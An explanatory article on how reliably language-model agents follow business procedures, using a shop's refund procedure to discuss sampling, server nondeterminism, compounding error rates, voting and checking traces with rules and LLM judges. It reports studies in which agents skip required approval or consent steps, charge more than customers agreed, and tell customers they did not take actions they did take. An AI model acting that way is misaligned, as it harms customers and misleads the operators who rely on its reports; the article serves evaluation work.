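# How reliably language models follow business procedures in deployed systems

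## What a procedure is, and where a model can be held to it

A procedure is a written sequence of steps, conditions and prohibitions that must be followed in every case of a given kind. Companies usually call it a standard operating procedure, or SOP. Banks have them for opening accounts, airlines for changing tickets, and shops for giving refunds. A company can train staff to follow the procedure or have programmers turn it into software. Staff can handle odd requests but sometimes skip a step, while software repeats the same steps every time but handles badly anything its programmers did not foresee.

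Companies can also give the written procedure to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, connect it to their order and payment systems, and let it deal with customers. A model can handle a rambling complaint that ordinary code could not. But nothing in the way a model works guarantees that it will carry out every step or follow the right order. How close a company can get to such a guarantee depends partly on the model and partly on what the company builds around it.

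### A refund procedure

Take an online shop that handles refunds like this:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Find the order.
3. Check that the request falls inside the 30-day refund window.
4. If the refund exceeds $200, obtain a supervisor's approval.
5. Get the customer's explicit consent to the refund.
6. Refund the original payment method, and no other.
7. Record the reason.

Some requests should be stopped before the last step. A customer who writes on day 45 is correctly refused at step 3. Step 4 applies only above $200. Step 6 prohibits sending the money to a different card, whatever reason the customer gives. The order of the steps also matters, because telling a supervisor about a payment after it has gone out does not count as getting approval.

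### How a model produces text and takes actions

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text.

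The model's input begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator (here, the shop) places before the conversation. In the simplest deployment, the operator pastes the seven steps into the system prompt and does nothing else.

A model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool, such as `lookup_order`, and gives its arguments, such as an order number. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Looking up an order only reads data. Skipped steps cause harm through write actions, which are tool calls that change records or move money, such as issuing a refund.

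An agent is a language model that works in a loop until the case closes. If the model's output contains a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. According to Anthropic, this cycle continues until the model responds without a tool call. In a refund case, that response is usually a message to the customer, whose reply starts the next cycle. A case's trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

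Claude's API is stateless, so the developer's software must send the full conversation with every request, according to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*. Unless someone builds a separate record of progress, the only sign that the supervisor has approved a refund is a line of text in that conversation. The model has to infer from the text which step it has reached on every pass through the loop.

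### Form, process and outcome

A company can specify the form, the process or the outcome of the refund desk's work. A requirement on form might be that a refund request must contain an order number and a positive amount. A requirement on process covers the content and order of the steps, and a requirement on outcome covers the state of the records once the case closes. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, as two runs of the same case show. The customer bought headphones for $240 twelve days ago, and they do not work.

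| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity | Customer confirms a code | Customer confirms a code |
| 2. Find the order | $240, headphones | $240, headphones |
| 3. Check the window | Day 12, inside | Day 12, inside |
| 4. Supervisor's approval | Supervisor approves | No request |
| 5. Customer's consent | Customer agrees to $240 | No question |
| 6. Refund | $240 to the original card | $240 to the original card |
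| 7. Record the reason | Faulty item | Faulty item |

Every tool call in both runs is well formed, and the final refund records have the same order, amount, card and reason. But Run B broke the procedure twice. Adherence is the degree to which the trace satisfies the procedure, whatever the final result, so Run B fails on adherence. A run like this, which reaches the right outcome but breaks the procedure, is a false pass.

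Skipping the supervisor's step matters even though the customer got the $240 they were owed, because the step exists for cases in which the supervisor would say no. An agent that skips it will pay those refunds too, and a shop that checks only its refund records will have no warning until one of the payments turns out to be wrong. For some procedures, the step is also an obligation in itself. A bank that must obtain a customer's consent fails in that duty if it doesn't obtain it, even if the customer would have consented.

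Researchers have built or found cases very close to Run B. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a support desk with a written procedure and produced runs in which the agent refunds the correct amount without the required eligibility check. The customer receives the same reply as in a compliant run. Mohammadi deliberately designed the refund tool to issue the refund anyway, "exactly as a real payments API would." *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that earn full marks on a benchmark while violating its procedure. In one of its airline cases, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209.

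Some alleged skips are less clear. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes another airline run that received full marks, in which the agent cancelled a reservation but did not fetch the details again to confirm the change. Checking again is sensible, but the missing step comes from a plan that the evaluation tool predicted. Skipping it is a breach only if the airline's procedure requires it, which is a good reason to write down the required steps before judging a trace.

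### Why the same case can run differently

Suppose the shop replays the headphones case with identical text. It may get Run A in the morning and Run B in the afternoon.

The most familiar cause is sampling. The decoder does not have to take the token with the highest score; in ordinary use it draws at random according to the probabilities. The formula for the probability of token *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

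where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a refund example with four possible next moves and invented scores: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0), deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Looking up the order is plainly the model's favourite, and the decoder still picks something else in more than a third of runs. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it drops to 45%. A real model spells out each of these moves over several tokens, but the first token that differs is enough to send the run down another branch, with a different tool call, a different result and a different history for every later step.

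Programmers write the control flow of ordinary code, the rules for which step follows which, in advance. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes asking a model what to do next as "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution".

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw. The formula does not allow division by zero, so software takes the top-scoring token every time instead. Even so, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation warned developers that results would not be fully deterministic at temperature 0.0. Anthropic now accepts only the default temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models.

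The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from arithmetic on the server. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores are calculated from an enormous number of such sums.

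To use its chips efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. The low-level routines on the chip split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the shop's request gets very slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives this as the main explanation. Engineers had often blamed the parallel design of the chips, on the theory that whichever core finishes first has its result added first, but the same matrix multiplication run repeatedly on the same chip gives the same answer down to the last bit. *LLM-42* (2026) also attributes the variation to batch size, and notes that the small differences spread through the layers of the model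 and into later tokens.

The lab showed this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds in the same order at every batch size, an approach called batch-invariant inference. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The approach is slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards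 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the same approach into SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. A company that runs its own model can switch such a mode on, but one that rents a model from a provider usually cannot. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not help with this kind of variation.

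The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a very small model, computed alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always among the 4.3% of choices where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. The figures will differ for larger models, but the mechanism suggests that a refund agent's output is most likely to change where its leading options are nearly tied. The effect also depends on input length. On one model, batching had no effect with 512-token inputs, but with 384-token inputs and moderate batch sizes it changed the scores at about half the steps. A shop that replays one test case and gets the same output every time may therefore have happened to choose an input length that batching doesn't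 affect.

Other causes are more mundane, and no decoder setting can prevent them. The order database may change between runs, a tool may time out, the provider may update the model, or the customer may phrase the complaint differently.

Much of this variation is harmless. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose treating two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps of the process use. Two differently worded apologies for the broken headphones are equivalent. Run A and Run B are also equivalent if the shop lists only the final refund record among those properties, but not if it also lists the approval and the consent. The shop has to decide which properties to list before it can tell whether its agent's variation matters.

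### Repeatable output can be wrong every time

Batch-invariant inference would make the headphones case come out the same way on every replay, but that outcome might be Run B.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its outcomes are perfectly predictable. The score is a sound measure of consistency, but not of correctness. The researchers separately score whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order from run to run, because an agent can reach the same outcome by many routes, and varying routes make compliance harder to audit.

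*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports an extreme case in which one model, asked ten times to select genes from a fixed table of statistics, gave the same answer every time, but that answer had nothing in common with the statistical reference. Removing randomness does not always make agents more reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) combined temperature zero with batch-invariant inference in three agents that operate a desktop computer, and two became more reliable while one became less reliable.

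Another limit of determinism is that it guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and a live refund desk almost never sees the same input twice. The next customer writes a different message about a different order, so being able to replay yesterday's case perfectly is little evidence of how the system will handle today's. Repeatability is worthwhile for diagnosis, because engineers who kept the full trace of a bad refund can replay it, change one thing, and see whether that thing was the cause.

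### Where a constraint can act

If the shop wants Run A every time, it can intervene at several points between the written procedure and the payment system.

- In the prompt, the operator states the procedure in words, and those words become part of the text from which the model computes its next token.
- In the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, further training makes output that follows the procedure more probable.
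- In the decoder, software blocks every token that would break a given format or grammar, a technique called constrained decoding.
- In the surrounding software, an ordinary program decides which step comes next and calls the model only within a step, which engineers call orchestration.
- At a gate, a check runs between the action that the model proposes and its execution, and can block it.

Prompting and training make a skipped approval less likely but not impossible. A decoder, a program or a gate can rule out an action entirely, but only if the restriction is written as a rule that software can test. That is easy for "no refund above $200 without an approval number" but hard for deciding whether "fine, whatever" counts as explicit consent. A model may have to make that judgement even in a system with many hard checks.

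Commercial agents already mix these approaches. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, including several coding agents. They found written policies in 14, approval by a person at run time in 15, and limits on what the agent can reach in 16. They consider plain-language policies "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because enforcement depends on the model's own compliance. Their concern is security, where an attacker may be trying to make the model break the policy. Most customers who request refunds are not attackers, so a plain-language policy might be enough for them if the shop has decided how often the model must follow it and the model meets that rate.

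## Setting the error rate a process can tolerate

The shop needs to know how many refund cases will go wrong, but most figures about models describe single steps or answers. If the model gets each of the seven steps right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole case is correct is p⁷.

| Correct per step | Correct cases | Faulty cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93.2% | about 680 |
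| 99.9% | 99.3% | about 70 |
| 99.99% | 99.93% | about 7 |
| 99.9986% | 99.99% | 1 |

The last row is calculated backwards from a tolerance of one faulty case in 10,000. With seven steps, p⁷ = 0.9999, so p is about 0.999986, which means about one error in 70,000 steps. When errors are rare, you can divide the tolerable error rate per case by the number of steps instead.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same relation to ask how many steps H a model can complete with success rate s:

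H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing a process without an error falls below one half at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth, for 99.9% accuracy, raises that to 693 steps, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal in a long process. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself.

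### When steps are not independent

If each of the seven steps has a 1% error rate, between 1% and 7% of cases will be faulty. The share is 1% when all the errors fall on the same cases, and 7%, the sum of the rates, when no case has more than one error. The 6.8% figure, which assumes that errors are independent, is therefore close to the maximum.

In practice, errors cluster on hard cases. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. It succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks, compared with the roughly 0.03% expected if all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent.

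Models are also more likely to make an error after they have already made one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models tracking a changing state through a chain of reasoning had an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. A case with one error is therefore likely to contain several. This does not reduce the number of error-free cases, which depends only on how often models make a first error.

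The simple formula can still be a fair approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks of increasing length, and a constant error rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Even so, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

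Agents can correct some errors before they matter. An agent that forgets to check the refund window at step 3 can still check it before step 6. How often agents do this depends heavily on whether anything alerts them. In Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025), agents recovered from 67% to 81% of injected tool faults such as time-outs. Many of these faults produce an error message, but a skipped approval does not. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 19% of its own erroneous steps in customer-service and tool-use tasks. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

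Other errors do no harm because the step did not apply. If one refund in ten exceeds $200, a model that skips the approval step 1% of the time breaks the procedure in 10 of 10,000 cases, not 100. A shop should therefore measure errors per case on its own mix of requests and use p⁷ only for a first estimate.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

An average success rate does not show whether failures are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. To find out, researchers run each task several times and report two figures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because customer service requires consistency. Pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that worked.

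If a task succeeds in c of n trials, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula for pass^k counts every possible group of k trials and gives the share in which all succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 trials, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are all successes, so pass^2 is 62.2%. Squaring the raw success rate would give 64%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) includes a proof that the counting formula is right on average and that raising the raw rate to a power overstates pass^k. The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that applying the power to the overall average instead generally gives a different quantity.

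Two systems with the same average can need quite different remedies:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 90% of tasks, always fails the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Passes every task 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Retrying is useless with the system that always fails the same tasks, but the shop can find out what those tasks have in common. If they all involve gift cards, for example, it can rewrite that part of the procedure or send gift-card refunds to staff. The system that fails at random has no such category to remove, so the shop needs to check every run or have the system attempt each decision several times before any money moves. Retrying doesn't help after a wrong refund has gone out, so a high pass@4 is only useful if the shop can identify a correct attempt before issuing the refund.

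The model gets one attempt at each real customer's case, so the number of faulty cases depends on pass@1 (which equals pass^1). Pass^k is useful for showing what kind of failure the shop is dealing with.

### How many test runs a claim needs

Ten passes in ten trials are weak evidence that a model is reliable. They give an estimated pass^4 of 100%, but a model that fails a quarter of the time would also pass all ten about 6% of the time.

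If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on f at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. So 300 runs without a failure show, at that confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

These must also be runs of different cases. If a test set has m cases and the shop runs each one n times, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the measured success rate as

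τ²/m + w/(mn)

where τ² is the variance in true success rates between cases and w is the average variance between runs of one case. More replays shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. A shop that replays 100 test refunds 300 times each has 30,000 runs and knows a lot about 100 refunds. It still knows rather little about the next customer, and less again if the test cases are easier than real ones.

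### Weighing errors by what they cost

Each type of error should have its own tolerable rate, because a missing note costs far less than a payment to a stranger. These rates can be set from a budget. Suppose the shop accepts an average loss of 5 cents per case from each type of error. The tolerable rate for each type is then 5 cents divided by the cost of one such error. The costs below are invented.

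| Error | Cost | Can the shop undo it? | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason not recorded | $2 | Yes, from the trace | 1 in 40 |
| Refund paid after the window | $50 | Sometimes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Refund sent to the wrong card | $500 | Rarely | 1 in 10,000 |
| Customer's private data given to a stranger | $50,000 | No | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Safety-critical industries also base their error targets on the consequences of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A refund desk doesn't need a target this strict, but it can also state a separate target for each kind of harm.

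Rabanser and colleagues define the risk from an agent's violations as their probability multiplied by their expected severity. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine on average. Likewise, the shop's budget of a 5-cent average loss is sensible for small, scattered errors, but not for an error that could ruin the business or that a faulty update might repeat in every case for a weekend.

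Testing is also impractical for the rarest errors, since showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million error-free runs. It is better to make such an error impossible, for instance by giving the agent no access to private data, or to make it reversible. If a shop holds refunds for an hour before paying them, staff have time to cancel one addressed to the wrong card, so the shop can accept a higher error rate from the model.

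### Very long runs and voting

Studies of tasks much longer than seven steps show how low the error rate per step can go and what it takes to lower it further.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can keep carrying out a plan they have been given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

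To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger models. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, also a 2025 model. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps. That is still seven times the error rate the shop can tolerate if it wants only one faulty case in 10,000, and adding numbers is easier than judging consent.

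Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got much further with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, by changing the system around it. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. Software called the model separately for each move, several times per move, and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

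The gain from voting is easy to derive. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative, and voting stops when one answer leads by k. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winning side has exactly k more votes than the other, so the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, and therefore

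P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 99%, a lead of two cuts the error rate per step to about one in 9,800, and a lead of three cuts it to about one in 970,000. If voting worked this well on all seven refund steps, a lead of three would comfortably meet the target of one faulty case in 10,000. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why three was enough for a million moves.

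All this depends on the votes failing independently. If the model misreads a particular case 60% of the time, p is 40%, and requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a correct result to 23%. Voting therefore helps when errors are random, but not when a system always fails on the same kind of case, such as gift cards. Meyerson and colleagues checked 10,000 sampled moves twice and found none that went wrong both times, but in the full run one move still needed 18 rounds of voting. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a less favourable case, in which models computed MD5, a standard checksum, through a long chain of tool calls. Voting removed almost all the remaining arithmetic errors, but most failed runs happened because the model tracking progress skipped or repeated steps, and one of these skips recurred at the same place.

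Votes must also be comparable. Two Hanoi moves can be checked for an exact match, as can two order numbers or two answers to whether day 45 falls inside a 30-day window. Two differently worded apologies can't be counted as the same vote unless something first decides that they mean the same thing. Whether someone consented can be reduced to a yes or no, but every vote would depend on how the model interprets the same "fine, whatever", so the votes could easily all be wrong together.

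## Testing whether the procedure was followed

A shop that tolerates one missing approval in 1,000 cases must be able to count missing approvals. Run A and Run B left identical refund records, so the shop's test must also examine the trace. To do that, the shop has to translate the procedure into a form that software can check.

### From clauses to test cases

Each clause of the procedure has to become a condition that a trace either meets or fails. The table does this for three steps of the refund procedure and pairs a case the agent should complete with one it should refuse.

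| Clause | Condition on the trace | Case to complete | Case to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Approval above $200 | An approval for this order and amount comes before the refund call | $240, supervisor approves | $240, supervisor declines |
| 5. Explicit consent | The customer agrees to the stated amount before the refund call | "Yes, refund the $240" | "Let me think about it" |
| 6. Original payment method | Every refund call names the card on the order | Customer accepts the original card | Customer accepts only a different card |

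*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) expresses conditions on order in a small language of checks on tool calls. `after(refund, approval)` means that if a refund call occurs, an approval call must come before it. `follows(refund, approval)` means that both calls must occur, with the approval first. An agent that never issues the refund passes `after` but fails `follows`, so the headphones case needs `follows`. The case in which the supervisor declines needs `no_call(refund)`, because a check that looked only for a request to the supervisor would pass an agent that asked, was refused and issued the refund anyway.

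An agent that refuses every request would pass every case in the last column, so the shop needs both kinds of case. It should also add cases at the limits: $200.00, which needs no approval; $200.01, which does; and requests on days 30 and 31.

For each case, the shop prepares test records, an opening message, the facts the customer knows, and the correct final state. Another language model usually plays the customer. The shop runs each case several times but spends most of its effort on new cases.

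Each run then gets an outcome check, which compares the final records with the correct state, and a process check, which applies the conditions to the trace. Averaging the two results would hide false passes, where a run reaches the correct state without following the procedure.

### When a model plays the customer

Simulated customers are cheap, but they are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. This matters for step 5, because a simulated customer that answers every question with a clear yes doesn't test how the agent handles an unclear reply such as "fine, whatever".

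Agents' success rates also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately.

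Simulated customers also depart from their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) grades the simulated customer separately from the agent, and the most common failure it reports barely affects the agent's score. In a few of the airline runs used in *Beyond Task Completion*, the customer confirmed an action and ended the chat in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

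Evaluating a simulator does not always reveal its biases. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers biased a simulated customer to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four evaluation suites for simulators detected the bias. A shop can reduce its exposure to such bias by scripting the replies that a clause depends on, such as "Let me think about it", and by having staff play the customer in a sample of cases.

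### Right records, wrong process

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for regulated customer service. It has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six domains. The researchers extracted obligations from regulatory texts and wrote them as 53 rule cards. Each card gives the source of the obligation, when it applies, what the agent must do, what evidence the trace should contain and how to grade it.

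One card comes from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. When a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must tell the customer so and give the address. The benchmark checks that the agent provides this information before asking the customer to confirm the dispute.

In the standard setting, the agent drafts an action, the simulated customer confirms it, and the surrounding software submits it. Code checks the final records. Fixed rules then check the trace for the order of events and for permissions. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's trace, uses a checklist to check what the agent had to say or avoid saying.

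Seven models each attempted the 120 tasks, for 840 runs. The final records were right in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 of those (13.8% of all runs) also passed the process check. The other 466 were false passes, which made up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of those with the right records.

| Domain | Right outcome | Passed both checks | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% | 88.6% |
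| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% | 62.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |

Banking and healthcare have similarly low joint pass rates for different reasons. The banking agents nearly always produced the right record but rarely followed the process, while the healthcare agents mostly failed to reach the right outcome. Healthcare's low false-pass rate therefore doesn't show that its agents followed the procedure well.

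One insurance run was a false pass. The agent corrected a faulty draft, had the customer confirm the new one, and submitted the right request for a total-loss review, but it never checked whether the person reporting the loss had the authority to do so.

Outcome scores can also mislead a company choosing between models. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both got the records right in 77.5% of runs, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%. These rankings are uncertain, since only six of the 21 pairwise differences in the study were statistically significant.

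*Beyond Task Completion* provides independent evidence that false passes are common. From 27% to 78% of the airline and retail runs that three models completed successfully contained a violation. The models completed only 2% to 24% of tasks without a violation all four times they attempted them. These figures count misstated facts and unanswered questions as well as skipped steps, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Yu and colleagues.

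### How far to trust the 80%

The size of the gap in Yu and colleagues' study depends heavily on the LLM judge. The judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, the fixed rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Without the judge's findings, the rules still reject 137 of the 582 runs with the right records, or 23.5%. At least one of these rules comes from a company workflow rather than from regulation. It requires insurance agents to read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority, and they broke it in 47 of the false passes.

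The grading is also all or nothing, because any failed finding fails the run, even one that the judge labels minor. If a judge applies ten checks and wrongly fails each of them 3% of the time, it will fail about 26% of flawless runs, assuming the errors are independent.

There is some evidence that the judge was not too strict. An expert graded 120 runs and agreed with it on 88.3%. The judge passed 33 runs and the expert passed 27, and the judge was more lenient in 10 of their 14 disagreements. But the comparison used one software-engineering expert and runs from one agent model, and the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge. The expert also failed 93 of the 120 runs, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed 77.5% of the time. With a second judge, GPT-6 Astra, the joint pass rate on 720 runs rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, though two models can make the same mistake.

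The 13.8% comes from seven agents that include none of the strongest models of late 2026. One of them, GPT-4o mini, is a 2024 model that passed both checks in 2.5% of runs. The study also kept only one run per model and task, so it does not show whether a model that passed would pass again. For the models it covers, at least about a quarter of the apparently successful runs broke an encoded rule, and probably far more did.

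Scoring choices had an even larger effect when Yu and colleagues compared two ways of submitting the final action. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the joint pass rate was 20.8% when the software submitted the confirmed draft and 0.8% when the agent could submit it directly. This gap is weak evidence for taking the last step away from the model, because the grader included a rule against direct submission, which was the agent's only way to finish in that condition. When the researchers removed all the checks on the submission mechanism, the rate for direct submission rose to 18.3%, and the remaining difference was well within what chance could produce.

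The rescoring goes a little too far, though, because two of the removed checks test whether the customer confirmed before submission and whether the submission matched what they confirmed, both of which the software is meant to guarantee. With only the ban on direct submission lifted, the rate was 7.5%. The comparison provides no evidence that software-controlled submission improves the rest of the procedure, such as disclosures. It also doesn't show how often an agent with direct access would submit without the customer's agreement. The paper states that both settings use the same recorded traces, but their outcome rates are 64.2% and 67.5%, which the same traces could not produce under one outcome check.

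### How accurate LLM judges are

Estimates of judge accuracy range from barely better than chance to about 95%. Much of the spread comes from what researchers ask the judge to decide.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on 318 simulated contact-centre conversations with known violations. To plant a violation, the researchers replaced a guideline with an incompatible version and had the agent follow that. Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95% of the violating turns, depending on the domain, and GPT-5 caught 78% to 84%. But even Gemini got every turn right in only 49% to 57% of conversations. That measure is stricter than a business needs, since the judge must also name the guideline that governs each turn. The violations are also unusually hard to detect, because the researchers selected ones that another judge had missed.

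As a judge, GPT-5 failed some turns that followed the procedure and passed some that broke it. In one conversation, a customer asked for documents by email, and GPT-5 failed the agent for not asking whether the customer preferred email or text message. It also passed an agent that kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a human. After training on 1,400 airline examples, the much smaller Qwen3-8B judged more whole conversations correctly than GPT-5 in all three domains. A company with labelled traces may therefore do better with a small specialised judge than with a large general one.

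*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse result for a judge that graded a simulated flight-booking agent. Two of the researchers labelled 208 instances by hand and disagreed on one. The judge matched their labels on 39.6% of instances, and it flagged 77% as violations when the researchers had found violations in 20%. For the rule that the agent must obtain explicit confirmation before changing anything, none of the judge's flags was correct. The agent had hardly ever changed anything, so there was usually nothing to confirm. A few lines of code can check the tool calls for changes.

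Repeated calls to the judge agreed more than 90% of the time, but the judge still made errors, so consistency is no substitute for a comparison with human labels. The errors increased when Mishra and colleagues trained another model to provoke violations and used the judge's verdicts in the reward. With one training method, the judge's flags on the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, and the code-based check confirmed none of them.

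Judges seem to do better when they have a narrow factual question or a full set of reference material. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of agents working under banking conduct rules, asked two judges whether the agent's messages matched its actions and told them not to assess compliance. The judges agreed on 98.4% of runs, and a human check largely supported them. In 26.1% of the 287 runs with a violation, both judges found that the agent had denied an action it had taken. Typically, it processed a withdrawal outside the permitted period and then told the customer that the period had expired. The shop should compare the agent's messages with its tool calls, even though no step of the refund procedure covers such denials.

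In *Beyond Task Completion*, the judge had the policy, the task's solution and the whole transcript. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as false passes and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They reviewed only flagged runs, so this does not show how many violations the judge missed.

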